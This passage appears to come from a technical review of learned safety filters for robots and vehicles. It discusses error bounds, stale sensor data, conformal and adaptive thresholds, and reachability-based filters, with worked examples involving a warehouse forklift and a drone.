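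A filter can also create this problem itself. For example, the camera-based filter of Tabbara and colleagues searches 200 candidate commands for one that passes. One network scores all of them, so its errors on different commands probably overlap, but its error rate for a single command can't be used as the error rate for the command the filter picks.

### One set of commands for every policy

Wan and colleagues propose that the filter calculate a whole set of permitted commands, without relying on any information from the policy about its proposed command. A command is viable if it keeps the machine safe and leaves it in a recoverable state. The designer then has to limit the probability that the set contains any non-viable command. The policy can only choose from this set, however often it retries.

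The probability that the set is wrong at a given step is the right one to limit because it equals the highest risk that any policy can create at that step. If the machine carries out a non-viable proposal, that command was in the set, so the set was wrong. Conversely, whenever the set is wrong, a worst-case policy that knows the true state can pick a non-viable command from it.

To build the set, the filter starts from a set $C$ of possible present states and permits only the commands that are viable in all of them:

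$$\hat{A} = \bigcap_{x \in C} A_{\text{viable}}(x).$$

The delay-resilient shield does this for a finite model. An ordinary barrier condition also defines a set of permitted commands, so it avoids the retry problem as long as the filter has the correct state.

Let $\Gamma$ be the probability that the true state leaves $C$ at any time during the run, and $\eta$ the probability that the fallback's advance certificate fails. If the filter calculates the intersection exactly, the probability of a safety violation is at most $\Gamma + \eta$ for every policy, although a poor policy triggers the fallback more often.

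$\Gamma$ has to cover all parts of the state together. If a designer gives each of 13 state variables its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct together only 51% of the time. The risk also accumulates over time. If the designer can only limit the failure probability to 0.1% per step, the bound on the total failure probability reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at 10 commands a second. As with the earlier methods, $C$ also has to cover any input delay and the hold.

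The result requires every command to pass through the filter before reaching the motors. Skipping the check when the network's reported confidence is high would violate this requirement, as would executing an unchecked command while a slow filter is still calculating. The designer must also certify the fallback in advance for every policy that might have been in control before it. $C$ must be valid for every policy too. A set based on the machine's maximum speed and acceleration meets this condition, but one based on test runs with a particular policy may not.

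### The limit on usefulness

A filter that always refuses is safe for any policy, provided the fallback works. To find out how useful a safe filter can be, Wan and colleagues consider two possible states and a command that is viable in only one of them. They define three quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the probability that the permitted set contains a non-viable command when the machine is in the state where the command is unsafe.
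- $\beta$ is the probability that the filter leaves the command out when the machine is in the state where it is safe.
- $\delta$ is the total-variation distance between the data from the two states, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event the filter could observe. It is 0 if the data look the same and 1 if the filter can always tell the states apart.

They prove that

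$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ \ge\ 1.$$

In the unsafe state, the filter permits the command with probability at most $\alpha$. The data from the safe state differ by only $\delta$, so the filter permits the command there with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$. This probability is $1-\beta$ by definition, so $\beta \geq 1 - \alpha - \delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.3 and the designer allows a risk of 1%, the filter has to refuse the command at least 69% of the time in the safe state.

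Wan and colleagues' bound applies directly to old data, although they do not discuss delay. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 0.4 seconds to cross an aisle. Its last image is 0.5 seconds old and shows a forklift standing one metre from the crossing. If the forklift has not moved, the robot can cross safely, because the forklift would cover only 0.8 m in that time even at its top speed of 2 m/s. If the forklift set off towards the crossing at top speed just after the image, it is in the crossing now. The last image is the same in both cases, so $\delta$ is zero and $\alpha + \beta$ is at least 1. A filter that lets the robot cross at most 1% of the time when the forklift has moved must therefore stop it at least 99% of the time when the forklift has not.

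A better filter cannot avoid this, but the designer can narrow the set of possible states. The table shows how far the forklift could travel between when the image was taken and when the robot finishes crossing.

| Situation | Farthest the forklift can travel | Can the filter permit crossing? |
|---|---|---|
| Data 0.5 s old, forklift speed up to 2 m/s | 1.8 m | No |
| Fresher data, 0.05 s old | 0.9 m | Yes |
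| Slower forklift, up to 1 m/s | 0.9 m | Yes |
| Better model: a standing forklift accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² | 0.81 m | Yes |

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe when the uncertainty remains. The designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example with a gate that keeps forklifts two metres from the crossing. The filter can permit commands that are safe in both cases, such as waiting in front of the aisle. If no such command exists, the fallback has to take over. All three require extra space or time. Similarly, measurement-robust filters and the small-aircraft filter need larger distances, and the delay-resilient shield collected fewer treasures.

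The bound applies to the risk in each state, so the average risk can still be low. If the forklift has moved in only one of 1,000 such cases, a filter that always lets the robot cross makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 crossings. But it fails every time the forklift has moved. A designer may accept that average risk, but should not describe it as safety in every possible state.

### When a learned filter discards the evidence

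A learned filter can face the same conflict even with a fresh image, because its network may discard the part that matters. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball that a planner pushes through a maze. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, compressed the camera images into 192 numbers, and a filter used those numbers to judge each action.

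One experiment used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It therefore accepted 19% of the dangerous actions and refused 81% of the safe ones. These two error rates add up to 100%, the minimum that the bound allows when $\delta$ is zero.

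Training a separate network on safety labels alone largely solved the problem. Its filter separated 86% of the pairs. In runs with the planner, a similar filter reduced the share of runs that ended in contact with the block from 11% to 1%, and the ball still reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as without a filter. With the filter based on the world model, the ball reached only 39%. The separate network could help because the block was visible in the images, but no network can detect the forklift's later movement in an image taken before it moved.

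Mootz and colleagues set the filter's threshold by conformal calibration. They scored known dangerous actions and chose a threshold that would let a new one pass with a probability of at most 2%, provided it came from the same distribution. This limit applies to each action separately, so a planner with ten independent tries could get a dangerous action past the filter as often as 18% of the time. They calibrated the filter on random actions and left extending the calibration to a planner's own proposals for future work.

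### What an error rate counts

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold while the robot is moving. Their method, ACoFi, uses a learned constraint estimator to predict how safe the robot will be after a command. One step later, it compares this prediction with a new estimate based on the next image. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the filter's current allowance, the filter becomes stricter. Otherwise, it relaxes slightly. When a command fails the filter's test, a second learned policy takes over, but nobody has certified that policy as safe.

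In the long run, the share of steps with such errors stays at or below a rate the designer chooses. Unlike the calibration of Mootz and colleagues, this result holds without any assumption about where the data come from. But it limits only the average, and Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft" guarantee. In their first test, they chose a rate of 20%. Starting from that rate, the filter could make five errors in a row with their settings before it was certain to hand over control. At ten steps a second, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s would travel 5 m during those five errors.

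That test used a simulated car with random changes to its speed and steering. In runs of about 600 steps, the car spent an average of 17.8 steps in states rated unsafe without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder driving task of 1,000 steps, with a target rate of 10%, the corresponding averages were 287, 140 and 20. The average number of goals reached fell from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. The unsafe-state counts are based on the learned estimator's ratings, not on recorded collisions.

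Neither test included delayed observations. Delay would also postpone the feedback that ACoFi uses to correct itself. *CoSMO* (2026), which applies a similar method to robot maps, proves that late feedback does not change the limit on the long-run average. However, that average then compares the current threshold with areas the robot mapped earlier. The proof needs two further assumptions to cover the area around the robot now. A filter could therefore meet its target rate on old data while failing to meet it now.

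A stronger kind of guarantee limits the probability of any violation during a whole run. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) record the largest error of a state estimator in each of 500 calibration runs. They use these errors to choose a limit such that the error in a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying within it at every sampling time. Between samples, the limit grows at a rate that the designer has to know. The filter keeps the machine safe for every state within that limit of the estimate, so at most one run in 20 should contain a violation. ACoFi with a 5% target would instead allow errors on about 50 of every 1,000 steps in every run.

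This guarantee holds only if the new run uses the same policy and filter as the calibration runs, unless a change of policy leaves the estimation errors unchanged. In Jahanshahi and Chen's simulation of a machine that avoids round obstacles, the command cancels out of the error equation, so the policy does not affect the error. The policy does affect it when the data are old and past commands are not recorded, as in the braking example. The growth rate printed for the simulation seems too small. It limits the change in the error to 0.0146 per second, but the permitted disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second along each axis. The simulated machine stayed safe more often than the guaranteed 95%, but these runs again had no delay.

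Gao and colleagues argue that a learned safety check needs evidence about its timing as well as its calibration, but none of these simulation studies provides evidence about timing.

### Reachability filters on real machines

Reachability analysis calculates how close a machine will come to a violation if it takes the best available action to avoid one from now on. For the braking vehicle, the result is $h = d - v^2/10$. A filter based on this calculation can act much earlier than one that uses distance alone. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares the two on a real robot arm with a learned policy. The reachability filter started correcting the arm 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before its closest approach to an obstacle, while the distance filter started only about 0.1 seconds before. Starting earlier might help the filter tolerate old data, but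 the comparison measured timing and smoothness, the obstacle was fixed, and no collisions occurred with either filter.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports another hardware test, in which a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a corridor on a test track. The filter kept the car inside, even with some wrong values for the road's grip, and often reversed the driver's steering near the edge. New state estimates arrived 200 times a second. The result is evidence about how the filter handles wrong grip values, which affect the car's motion differently from old position data.

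Reachability calculations usually take too long to repeat for every new scene, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains a network to approximate them. The network predicts only a correction for the robot's motion, such as its braking distance, and the filter subtracts this from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction can't be negative, so the filter never counts a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, however wrong the network is. But if the network predicts a braking distance of 8 m when the robot needs 10 m, the filter will brake too late. The dissertation reports fewer collisions than simpler methods in simulation and on real robots, but does not prove that the learned function satisfies the barrier condition.

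Even an exact function covers only the obstacles in the latest observation. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) present a filter that simulates several fallback manoeuvres against the latest map and chooses one that stays safe for a limited time. They tested it on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a drone. They point out that the next map may show an obstacle that leaves no safe manoeuvre.

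The dissertation derives a condition that prevents such surprises when obstacles stand still and first appear at the edge of the sensing range. The sensing range, minus the distance the robot travels between observations, must exceed the distance it needs to avoid an obstacle. If observations arrive late, the subtracted distance must include the robot's travel over the full age of the data. One of the dissertation's drone models senses 3 m in each direction, flies at up to 2 m/s along each axis and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 2 m to stop, so its data must never be more than 0.5 seconds old. An obstacle hidden behind another one could first appear closer than 3 m, which would violate the condition's assumption.

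If obstacles can also approach at 1 m/s, the drone needs 4 m to stop from full speed, because the obstacle moves 2 m while the drone brakes. Even current data would not be enough unless the drone can dodge sideways. If the drone flies at 1 m/s, it needs only 1.5 m to stop, and data up to 0.75 seconds old would be acceptable.
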